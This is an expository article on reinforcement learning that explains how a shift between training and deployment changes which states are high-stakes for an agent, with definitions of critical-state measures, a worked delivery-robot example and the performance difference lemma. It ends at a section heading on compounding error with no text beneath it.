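# How a shift between training and deployment changes which states are high-stakes for an agent

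## Agents, states and the two settings they act in

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions, choosing each in response to its current situation. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a chatbot that searches files and runs programs for its user. Developers train an agent in one setting, such as a simulator or a collection of recorded tasks, and then use it in another, which is called deployment. The two settings never match exactly. A situation that was rare in training may come up every day in deployment, and a mistake that was harmless in training may do serious harm there. A high-stakes situation is, roughly, one where a wrong action has serious consequences, so a change of setting can alter which situations are high-stakes.

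Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco faced such a change on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and traffic signals went dark along major roads. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation before driving on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this had worked in smaller outages, and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed. Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a city supervisors' hearing the following March. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the vehicle. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled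 cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

These cars had met dark signals before, but this time more of them met one at once and answers took longer to arrive. Waymo had adopted the request for confirmation as a precaution in its early deployment, so the cars had not necessarily learned it, but a learned habit can fail in the same way. Other failures begin with a situation that the software does not recognise. Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because the software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). By November the company was recalling its whole fleet of 4,488, again over closed freeway lanes and also because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (*Waymo Issues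 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

### States, actions and values

The terms for describing such cases come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. For example, an agent might be a delivery robot that carries parcels through a large building and makes decisions at three points on its route. At a corridor junction it picks a direction, at a ramp it picks a speed, and at a loading dock it either stops short of the edge or drives on.

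Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, where they model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. A state, s, is the situation in which the agent chooses. The robot's state consists of its location, what it is carrying and whether the dock gate is open. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. The reward r(s, a) is a number for taking action a in state s, high for delivering a parcel and low for dropping one. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts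 its parameters to increase the rewards.

A robot that went by the next reward alone would never climb a ramp for the sake of a delivery on the far side. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. If no single reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

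Two functions then measure how well the agent can expect to do. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and only afterwards follows π. The two are linked by

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)],

where E stands for the average over the possible next states. In the other direction, V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π might pick.

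There is always at least one policy that does as well as possible from every state. Its value functions are V* and Q*. An optimal action in s is one with the highest Q*(s, a), and that highest value equals V*(s). Suppose the robot's present policy π always drives off the edge of the dock. Then Q^π is low for any turn at the junction that leads to the dock, even a sensible one, because it includes the later accident. Q* is the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, so it measures that one choice without the effect of later mistakes.

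Values leave out how often a state comes up. That is the state's occupancy: how often a given policy in a given environment visits it. Chen and colleagues define it as

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s),

with the sum running over all time steps t. Each term is the chance of being in s at step t, discounted in the same way as the rewards, and the factor in front makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. For a task that ends, such as a single delivery round, the average number of visits per round is a simpler measure. Occupancy depends on where the agent starts, what it does and how the world responds. The same policy can therefore have a different occupancy in every building, and retraining the robot can change its occupancy even if nobody touches the building.

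### Language models as agents

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the formulation of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the state is the user's prompt together with the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic, since the next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. The reward is zero until the model emits the token that ends its reply, when it receives a score for the whole reply. Rewards are not discounted. *CPGD* (2025) presents both this description and a coarser one that is also in use. In the coarser description, the state is the prompt alone, the action is the entire reply, and the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends after one step.

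A single-step description doesn't fit a model that works through a long task with tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as acting over many steps in a world they see only in part. Some of their actions are ordinary text. Others, such as a web search or a command, fetch information or change something outside the conversation, with uncertain results. Strictly speaking, the state is the whole world, including files the model has never opened, and the model receives only observations of it. In practice, the record of the conversation or task so far is treated as the state, because the model has little else on which to base its choices.

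That record grows with every exchange, so a long conversation is a different state from a short one even if the user's latest message is the same. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked more reliably in common, short exchanges than in long ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. The model may correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. This is evidence that an agent's reliability varies with the state. OpenAI did not say how many long conversations were in the model's training, so it is unclear whether rarity in training was the reason.

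### Five kinds of distribution shift

Researchers have used "distribution shift" for several different mismatches: between the paths that an agent takes, between the states it visits, between old data and new. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to classify shifts by their source instead. They start from a single step of interaction, in which the agent is in state s, receives an observation o, takes action a, reaches state s′ and collects reward r. The joint probability of all five splits into factors:

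p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

A separate mechanism produces each factor. (For p(s) this holds only at the start of an episode, because every later state comes out of the previous transition.) A distribution shift is a difference in the joint probability between two settings, with the policy's parameters the same in both, and it requires that at least one mechanism has changed. That gives five kinds, here with the delivery robot as the example:

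- a change in starting states, p(s₀): the robot begins its rounds at the loading dock instead of the mail room
- a change in how the world responds, p(s′ | s, a): the ramp is wet, and the same braking command stops the robot later
- a change in rewards, p(r | s, a, s′): the operator now treats a late parcel as a failed delivery
- a change in what the agent observes, p(o | s): someone knocks the camera, and the ramp appears further to the left than it is
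- a change in how the policy runs, p(a | s, o): engineers store the network's outputs at lower precision to suit a cheaper chip, and some close decisions come out differently

Language models can face the same five kinds of shift between training and deployment. In deployment, users may make different requests, a tool may behave differently, the graders may want something else, a web page may be truncated, or the provider may serve a compressed version of the model.

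The definition is narrower than common usage. It excludes ordinary learning, although learning changes the policy and therefore the states that the agent visits. It also excludes gaps in the data. If the data were collected under one policy and a new policy takes the agent to parts of the building that it avoided under the old one, no mechanism has changed, so Wibowo and colleagues do not count the gap as a source of shift. Such a gap is nonetheless the main obstacle to off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's performance from data that another policy produced.

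Movement alone is not a shift either. Obstacles that advance one cell at every step change the scene, but they follow a fixed rule, and only a new rule would count as a shift. By that standard, the San Francisco blackout on December 20 is a borderline case. If power failures are part of the ordinary workings of a city, it was a rare draw from an unchanged distribution. If the ordinary workings are those of a normal week, the way the world responded had changed. The stalled cars were in the way on either reading, and for judging which states matter, the occupancy is more useful than whether the blackout is called a shift.

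A shift can also be invisible to the agent. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, 70% of an agent's episodes begin on the left and 30% on the right, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later the proportions are reversed and the camera mirrors the image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both settings, even though both the starting states and the way the camera reports them have changed. The agent can detect the difference from its own data only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

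The taxonomy also classifies changes by whether they happen between training and deployment, during use while the agent is still learning, or both.

### Tests of each kind

To compare the five kinds in a controlled setting, Wibowo and colleagues built a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one goal. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it saw only the cells around it. They trained agents with three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns estimates of Q, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. Training ran for 400 episodes, and after episode 250 they changed only one mechanism. They moved the starting positions from the bottom edge to the right edge, set the obstacles in motion, changed the sizes of the rewards, shifted the agent's view by one cell along both axes, or rounded the numbers from which the agent picks its action. The table gives the average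 success rate over the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it, across five runs.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| After a change in starting states | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| After a change in how the world responds | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| After a change in rewards | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| After a change in observation | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
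| After a change in how the policy runs | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The displaced view harmed DQN most and PPO hardly at all. The moving obstacles harmed PPO most, while DQN recovered well from them. Two of PPO's figures rise because it was still improving at episode 250, and it did even better when nothing changed. Results varied widely from run to run, and several of the differences between algorithms are small by comparison.

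These tests have a more serious limit as evidence about deployment, because the agents kept learning after the change and many deployed agents do not. Wibowo and colleagues also reported an immediate effect, the difference between the last success rate before the change and the first one after it, which never exceeded 0.02. But their success rate is a running average over 50 episodes, so one episode cannot move it by more than 0.02. The experiment therefore provides evidence about recovery but almost no evidence about the first hours of deployment for an agent whose training is over.

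Better evidence on that point comes from published benchmarks that Wibowo and colleagues re-sorted by kind of shift. In these benchmarks, the policy was fixed before the change. A PPO policy for a simulated running robot scored 5,751 under its training conditions. Its score fell to 901 with random noise in its observations and to 3,790 with noise of the same nominal size in its actions, though equal noise need not mean an equally severe change. In a driving simulator, a policy from the SVEA method lost nothing under mild changes in weather and light, but lost about 96% of its score on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. Both driving changes are classified in the taxonomy as changes in starting states.

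## What makes a state high-stakes

Researchers cannot tell from a fall in an agent's average score which decisions caused it. To find those decisions, they need to measure how much a decision matters in a given state. They have proposed several measures, usually under the name "critical state", that disagree on some cases that matter a great deal in deployment.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a critical state as one in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. It notes that in most states the outcome is much the same whatever the agent does. A car on an empty motorway can speed up or slow down slightly, or drift a little to one side, with little effect, but a car behind a vehicle that slams on its brakes has to slow down at once. Huang and colleagues needed a formula to identify critical states because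 they wanted to show them to the people who supervise a robot, an idea they tested in two user studies.

### Four measures

They offered two. The simpler one uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

The entropy of an agent's action choices in a state is zero if the agent always picks the same action there, and highest if it picks every action equally often. A state counts as critical if this entropy is below a threshold. The reasoning is that an agent which has learned that only one action is acceptable takes that action almost every time.

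Their other formula compares action values, and a state counts as critical if the result is above a threshold:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

Both the maximum and the average are over all actions in s. Their difference is the return the agent would lose, on average, by taking one random action instead of the best one. Huang and colleagues found this difference more reliable than entropy, because a policy trained to act randomly can exploit quirks of the simulator to look more random than it is.

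An older measure takes the best value minus the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

One measure of how high-stakes a state is for an agent is the gap between the expected returns of its best and worst actions there. Clouse introduced this measure in the 1990s as a sign of a learner's confidence. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used it to decide when a trained agent should advise a beginner. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used it to pick scenes for a short video summary of an agent's behaviour.

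The fourth measure is the variance of Q across actions. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derived it from the variance of the return G. Some of that variance comes from the choice of action and some from luck afterwards. They defined a state's importance as the part that disappears once the action is fixed:

Var(G | s) − E[Var(G | s, a)] = Var(Q(s, a))

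The E on the left is the average over actions. Karino and colleagues gave every action equal weight and labelled the top 10% of states as critical. A threshold of that kind always labels some states as critical, even in an environment that has no critical states.

If the action values come from Q*, the last three measures all summarise the losses from the possible actions. The loss from taking action a in state s is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the expected return given up by taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Best minus worst is the largest loss, best minus average is the mean loss, and the variance measures the spread of the losses.

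The table applies the measures to the delivery robot, with invented values and four actions in each state. At the junction, the corridors differ slightly in length. On the ramp, three speeds are safe and the fastest tips the robot over. At the dock edge, only stopping is safe. In the last row, the robot has already gone over the edge. The entropy is for a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/5), so better actions are more likely.

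| State | Q* of the four actions | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 10, 8, 8, 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | 10, 10, 10, −90 | 25 | 100 | 1,875 | 1.10 |
| Dock edge | 10, −90, −90, −90 | 75 | 100 | 1,875 | 0.00 |
| Over the edge | −90, −90, −90, −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

The ramp and the dock edge score the same on both best minus worst and variance, although a robot choosing at random would have an accident one time in four on the ramp and three times in four at the dock. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) objects to best minus worst on the grounds that a state with several good actions is less critical than one where a single action is clearly superior. It proposes also considering how close the agent is to its goal, judged by the value of the state. That factor alone would not separate the ramp from the dock edge, since V*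 is 10 in both.

Best minus average does separate them, but it depends heavily on how many harmless actions there are. If the ramp had 100 speeds and only one tipped the robot over, best minus average would fall to 1, below the junction, while best minus worst would stay at 100. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for a car on a straight, empty road. A sharp turn would put the car into a wall, but most actions hardly matter, so the variance may be low. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that best minus worst has the opposite weakness, because when there are many actions, the worst may be one that no agent would consider. The choice between these measures therefore depends on which mistakes are plausible. A random steering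 fault could produce any action, whereas a trained policy usually errs towards actions that look reasonable.

Entropy also can't distinguish critical states for the many trained agents that always take the action with the highest Q. Their entropy is zero everywhere, so every state looks critical, including the junction. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training their policies to maximise the return plus a bonus for entropy. Such a policy acts randomly only where doing so barely lowers the return. Without the bonus, low entropy may reflect only the way the developers trained or ran the agent. A language model that always emits its most probable token is also deterministic, but its entropy can still be computed from the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

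### Critical states and the agent's total shortfall

These measures capture how much a choice matters once the agent is in a state, but not how often the agent gets there or how often it chooses badly. A state's loss contribution includes all three, as the number of visits times the chance of a wrong action times the value lost by taking that action. The contributions of all states add up to the agent's total expected shortfall against an optimal policy.

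Suppose the robot passes the junction 20 times per round and takes a wrong corridor one time in ten, losing 2 points for each mistake. The junction contributes 20 × 0.1 × 2 = 4 points of loss per round. The robot comes to the dock edge once in ten rounds and drives over it in one of every 1,000 visits, losing 100 points. The dock edge contributes 0.1 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.01 points per round. A mistake at the dock edge loses 50 times as many points as one at the junction, yet the junction contributes 400 times as much loss. An engineer who wants a higher average score should start with the junction, but one deciding where to put up a barrier should look at the dock edge, because its contribution is small only as long as visits and errors remain rare.

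When criticality is defined using Q*, it depends on the environment and the rewards, so retraining the agent does not change which states are critical. A state's contribution to the loss also depends on the policy, which determines the errors the agent makes in that state and influences how often the agent visits it.

Torrey and Taylor's experiments show why the chance of a mistake deserves separate attention. In the game Pac-Man, a trained agent could give a beginner 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. One teacher gave its advice in the first 1,000 states. Another saved it for important states, where the gap in value between the best and worst actions was large. When teacher and student were the same type of agent, saving advice for important states worked slightly but consistently better. A teacher that also knew the student's intended move, and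 advised only when that move was wrong, did better still because it used no advice on moves the student would have got right anyway. In most games a teacher cannot know the intended move, but one that predicted it with about 80% accuracy still did better than one that went by importance alone.

Some recent definitions of "critical state" depend on the agent's weaknesses. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where adjusting the policy brings larger gains in performance. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that use tools, requires headroom, meaning that some action must do better than a reference policy does on average. By these definitions, a dock edge where the robot always stops is not critical, however deep the drop. The definitions suit a developer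 choosing where to train. For an overseer, who decides whether to deploy an agent or when to intervene, they leave out the places where a new mistake would do the most damage.

Leaving out how often a situation occurs can also mislead people. Amir and Amir ranked scenes by importance alone, and participants in their study sometimes justified a choice between two agents by citing a single event in the video. The researchers recommended telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give one event too much or too little weight.

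### Hard cases

Suppose the building has a second dock that the robot's routes never reach. The drop is just as deep there, so the edge is a critical state, but its loss contribution is zero. Most practical methods would also miss it, because they only search states the agent has visited. Amir and Amir drew their scenes from 50 simulated games, and in large environments Karino and colleagues ranked recently visited states. An engineer could evaluate the agent's Q function at the second dock, but the values would be extrapolated from other places.

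Once the robot is falling, every action is equally disastrous, so all three value-based measures are zero. That is correct for the choice of action, because the decision that mattered came earlier, at the edge. The choice of action can also stop mattering when things are going well. In the game Breakout, Karino and colleagues found that a state was no longer critical once the paddle was certain to hit the ball whatever the agent did.

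An overseer still cannot ignore such states, because the measures depend on which actions are available, and a human supervisor often has options that the agent lacks. If the robot could sound an alarm to warn people below, for example, its fall would again be a critical state.

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) use "critical" in a different sense, which would include the falling robot, in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*. They trained one network to predict the return from a video of an episode and another to find the few frames that suffice for the prediction, without using the agent's actions. A frame of the robot in mid-air would predict the return very well, even though the robot has no choice left to make. Bottlenecks, which are states that connect two parts of an environment, are a related concept. The robot may pass through a certain doorway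 on every trip, but the doorway is not high-stakes if the robot can turn round after a wrong move.

The measures differ most in a state where the agent is confident and wrong. Suppose the robot learned its job in a building where a gentle slope led down from the dock, and it now always drives on at a sheer edge. Measured with Q*, the error loses 100 points and has probability 1, so every visit adds 100 points to the shortfall. Zero entropy marks the state as critical, but it would mark every state as critical under a deterministic policy. The robot's own Q function may rate driving on only slightly above stopping, so best minus average is small and the state looks harmless. If each action is weighted by its probability, the variance is exactly zero, because the robot always takes the same action there.

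Huang and colleagues dealt with such errors by comparing the policy's critical states with those a human expert would name. The policy's list may omit a state that the expert considers critical, such as a red light, or include one that the expert does not, such as an empty pedestrian crossing. A state may also appear on both lists while the policy takes the wrong action in it. In the slope example, the dock edge would be missing from a list based on the robot's values, and the expert would have to notice its absence.

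Finally, a state may matter only because the agent is likely to go wrong later. Suppose the best corridor from the junction leads to the dock, but the robot always drives off the dock. Under Q*, the junction is still a minor choice, with a difference of 4 between the best and worst corridors. Under Q^π, the dock corridor is worth about −90 and the others still about 8 or 6, so the difference is about 98. Spielberg and Azaria give a milder example from basketball, where a chance to shoot from long range matters less to a novice, who will probably miss, than to a professional.

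Both answers are correct, but they suit different purposes. Loss contributions should be computed with Q*, because Q^π would count the same accident at both the junction and the dock. A supervisor who cannot repair the robot's behaviour at the dock before tomorrow should use Q^π and keep the robot out of that corridor.

### The agent's own estimate of the stakes

For most real agents nobody knows Q*, so the measures have to use a Q function that an agent learned in training. This function is an estimate with errors, and it describes the training environment. If a dock gate was always closed in training, the agent cannot have learned what happens when it is open. Because of these limits, Torrey and Taylor used the trained teacher's values rather than the beginner's. Amir and Amir used each agent's own values and warned that a weak agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider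 important. They suggested combining the estimates of several agents as one improvement, but agents trained in the same environment may share the same gaps.

More training does not always improve the estimate of a state's criticality. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked criticality in DQN agents during training, measuring it as the variance of the learned Q-values across actions. One environment was a maze in which the agent had to pass through a gap between two cliffs. The gap was 0.3 units high and each move covered 0.5 units, so moving up or down inside it ended the episode. The other was a simulated motorway, where they tested the agents on four scenes with little room to manoeuvre.

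For each environment, they trained five agents on a fixed schedule that steadily reduced the share of random exploratory actions, and five on an adaptive schedule that reduced exploration only when the average reward improved. In the maze, both groups earned similar rewards, and their scores levelled off after about 1,200 episodes. The agents on the fixed schedule at first gave the gap a high criticality but later stopped doing so, while those on the adaptive schedule appeared to continue. On the motorway, criticality under the fixed schedule rose for about 1,000 episodes and then declined in all four scenes, even as performance continued to improve. Under the adaptive schedule it declined in only one scene, though the results varied considerably between runs. The researchers call this decline in criticality the unlearning of criticality.

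The gap was as dangerous at the end of training as at the beginning, so it was the agents' estimate that had changed. The cause is less clear. Both groups visited the gap about equally often, averaging 5,700 and 6,033 visits, so the forgetting wasn't simply due to a lack of visits. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the adaptive schedule provided more useful variety of experience. But the agents that forgot had spread their actions more evenly in the gap, including the fatal moves up and down, at least for the first 750 episodes. Falling more often evidently did not protect them from forgetting. The study shows that unlearning can happen, but it had only five agents in each group and took its maps of the maze from single runs, so it can't establish how common unlearning is.

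It also supplies an example of a policy that performs very well in training but has the wrong critical states. Huang and colleagues left open whether to trust such a policy, but they suspected that it does not really understand the task and will fail somewhere outside its training distribution. The 2025 experiments produced agents of this kind but did not move them to a changed environment, so they did not test this suspicion. An agent that never makes the fatal move in the gap does not need an accurate value for that move as long as nothing changes, but the missing value could matter if something pushes the agent off course.

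### Unfamiliar and uncertain states

An unfamiliar state, meaning one that was rare or absent in training, is not necessarily high-stakes. A corridor in a new colour is harmless if the robot drives through it as before, while the dock edge is dangerous even though the robot passes it every morning. Unfamiliarity affects how likely the agent is to choose a wrong action, and often how accurate its value estimates are, but not how bad a mistake would be.

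Uncertainty is easier to confuse with high stakes because researchers have used it as a sign of them. Huang and colleagues took low entropy as the sign, but in *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that critical states had clearly higher entropy than others in language models that answer questions by searching the web. They measured how critical a state was by having the model choose its action again several times, letting it finish each time by always taking the most probable continuation, and calculating the standard deviation of the final reward. In over half of the 294 states, drawn from 70 tasks, a new choice made almost no difference to the reward, while in about 10% the standard deviation exceeded 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5 for a reward between 0 and 1). *DiVeR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robots, whose sampled actions differed more just before grasping an object than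 while the arm moved through free space.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with a reward for randomness, which encouraged them to act randomly wherever doing so lost little other reward. Low entropy was therefore a sign that the policies had learned to treat the choice of action as important. In a search agent, high entropy more often reflects uncertainty between plausible options. Part of Shen and colleagues' result also follows from their definition. If a model always picks the same action, resampling the action changes nothing, so the state scores zero even if that action is a serious mistake.

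The link is weaker still for single tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes high-entropy tokens as forks where a chain of reasoning can take different directions. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens relate to planning, and that many only vary the phrasing. For example, a model may be uncertain whether to write "Okay" or "Alright", though the choice does not affect the answer (*Filtered Reasoning Score*, 2026). Low entropy does not guarantee safety either, since some low-entropy tokens belong to confident hallucinations (*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, 2026). *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in this literature on whether high entropy marks real forks or only uncertainty.

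Q-based measures can also mislead. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that a high variance of the learned Q may mean that the network's value estimates are uncertain, rather than that the actions really differ.

Luck after a decision can also make the decision look more important than it is. In one group of test runs, Chen, Zhao and colleagues saw a model give the same kind of correct refusal every time, but the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later, so the refusal looked decisive when judged by its outcomes. To separate the effect of the choice from the effect of later events, they fixed the conversation up to a given point, sampled several replies, and continued from each reply several times. Comparing the average rewards of the replies shows how much the choice matters, while differences among continuations of the same reply are noise.

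They then checked whether this measure could predict where training would help. In one set of tasks, the user asks for something before the necessary tool is available, and the tool appears a turn later. The measured effect of the choice was larger for the reply after the tool appeared (0.027) than for the reply before (0.010). Training only the later reply raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, averaged over four runs, but training only the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%. In tasks where the user left out a detail and supplied it a turn later, the measure was higher for the earlier reply. Training only that reply raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, and training only the later one raised it to 44.5%. The second comparison is weak evidence because it rests on 200 test items and a single run for the alternative, but the first shows a large difference between two adjacent turns of the same conversations.

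## Three ways a shift changes which states matter

A shift can make a state matter more in three ways. The agent may reach the state more often, choose wrongly there more often, or lose more from each wrong choice. These three factors multiply to give the state's loss contribution, and a short proof shows that the contributions of all states add up to the agent's total shortfall.

### Deriving the decomposition

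Suppose the delivery robot starts in state s₀ and follows its policy π. At step t it is in state s_t, takes action a_t and collects reward r_t. The cost of that action is V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t), which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. By the definition of Q*,

V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_t) − E[r_t + γ V*(s_{t+1})]

Now multiply both sides by γ^t and add up all the steps. Every V* after the first appears twice, with a minus sign at one step and a plus sign at the next, so these terms cancel. Only V*(s₀) and the rewards remain. Averaging over everything that can happen under π gives

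V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)) ]

The optimal return minus the agent's return is therefore the expected sum of the losses in return from the agent's actions in the states it visits.

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved this result for any two policies. It is now called the performance difference lemma, and the version above is the special case where one policy is optimal. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the discount factors disappear (lecture notes, *Performance Difference Lemma*), and the values also depend on how many steps are left.

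The formula combines the states that the agent visits with values that assume optimal behaviour afterwards. A proof in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows why. Suppose the robot drives for the first t steps and a perfect driver then takes over. If the perfect driver takes over immediately, there is no shortfall. Each step of delay adds the loss from one more action by the robot, in whatever state it has reached. If the perfect driver never takes over, these losses add up to the whole shortfall.

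Kakade and Langford also pointed out what they called a measure mismatch. With the two policies swapped, the lemma expresses the same shortfall in terms of Q^π and the states that an optimal policy would visit. An agent may therefore find nothing to improve in the states it usually visits and still be far from optimal, because the gains are in states it rarely visits.

Grouping the sum by state gives the three factors:

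total shortfall = Σ visits(s) × chance of a wrong action(s) × cost of a wrong action(s)

If several wrong actions are possible in a state, the cost is their average, weighted by how often the agent takes each one.

### The robot before and after a shift

The next table applies this to 1,000 delivery rounds. The figures are invented and simpler than the earlier ones for the same robot. In deployment, new signs confuse the robot at the junction, ice on the ramp makes a wrong speed ten times as harmful, and the robot reaches the dock edge 100 times instead of once.

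| State | Training: visits × error rate × cost | Loss | Deployment: visits × error rate × cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 900 × 0.02 × 1 | 18 | 900 × 0.2 × 1 | 180 |
| Ramp | 100 × 0.02 × 5 | 10 | 100 × 0.02 × 50 | 100 |
| Dock edge | 1 × 0.5 × 10 | 5 | 100 × 0.5 × 10 | 500 |
| Total | | 33 | | 780 |

The total loss rises from 33 to 780, and the dock edge moves from last place to first, going from 15% of the loss in training to 64% in deployment. The robot chose wrongly there half the time in training too, but one visit in 1,000 rounds was too few for this to affect its average score or to teach it much.

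Ranking states by cost per mistake alone would give a different order. The dock edge comes first in training, at 10 points per mistake, and the ramp comes first in deployment, at 50. An overseer who listed the critical states during training would have put the dock at the top, where it turned out to belong, while an engineer who ranked states by their share of the loss would have put it at the bottom. The overseer's list was safer here because the cost of a mistake does not depend on how often the robot visits a state, but it would still have understated the ramp's cost by a factor of ten.

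Because the factors multiply, several changes in the same state can add far more loss together than the sum of what each would add alone. Suppose ice also forms at the dock and raises the loss from a mistake there from 10 points to 100. The ice alone would add 45 points of expected loss and the extra visits alone would add 495, but together they add 4,995.

### Which shift moves which factor

Each of the five kinds of shift starts with different factors. The table assumes a fixed policy.

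| What changes | Visits | Chance of a wrong action | Cost of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Changes directly | Same | Same |
| How the world responds | Changes directly | Changes if a different action is now best | Changes directly |
| Rewards | Same | Changes if a different action is now best | Changes directly |
| What the agent observes | Changes through the agent's actions | Changes directly | Same |
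| How the policy runs | Changes through the agent's actions | Changes directly | Same |

A change in rewards can turn a robot's good behavior into an error even if the behavior stays the same. If the operator starts counting late parcels as failed deliveries, the slow speed that used to be best on the ramp may become a mistake.

When a shift changes what the agent observes, some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because V* assumes an agent that knows the true state. If someone knocks the robot's camera so that two corridors look alike, even the best policy for that camera will sometimes pick the wrong corridor, and retraining cannot recover that loss.

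The shortfall also differs from the drop in performance that an operator would notice. If ice forces even a perfect driver to take a detour, the optimal return falls, and the robot's return falls by that amount plus the rise in its shortfall. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* give a version of the lemma that compares one policy's returns in two environments with the same starting states. For each state and action in the new environment, it adds the change in immediate reward to the change in the expected value of the next state, using the policy's values from the old environment.

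The notes derive a worst-case bound from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities change by more than D in any state, the return changes by at most D/(1 − γ)². (For transitions, D is the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all next states.) With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the largest return possible. The true effect can be smaller but still serious. For example, an agent that earns 1 point at every step has a return of 100. If the shift adds a 0.5% chance per step of a permanent breakdown, D is 0.01 and the return falls to about 67.

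### Errors that change later visits

The three factors are not independent, since an error can send the agent to states it would otherwise have avoided. The table for the robot does not show why the dock has 99 more visits in deployment. An additional 99 rounds may now begin there, or 99 of the robot's 180 wrong turns at the junction may end there, in which case the new signs account for all the extra visits.

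Each state contributes the same loss in both cases, but the benefit of putting the old signs back differs. It saves 162 points if the rounds begin at the dock and 657 if the signs send the robot there, because most of the dock's losses then disappear too. A state's contribution is therefore only the loss from wrong actions in that state, and preventing those actions may save much more. Teaching the robot to stop at the edge would save the dock's 500 points in either case.

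Errors can also reduce how often an agent reaches later states. A robot that tips over on the ramp never gets beyond it, so making the ramp safer exposes the robot to more of the dangers further on. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to tell from an agent's data alone which mechanism has changed. In practice, someone would have to check the signs and the delivery schedule.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

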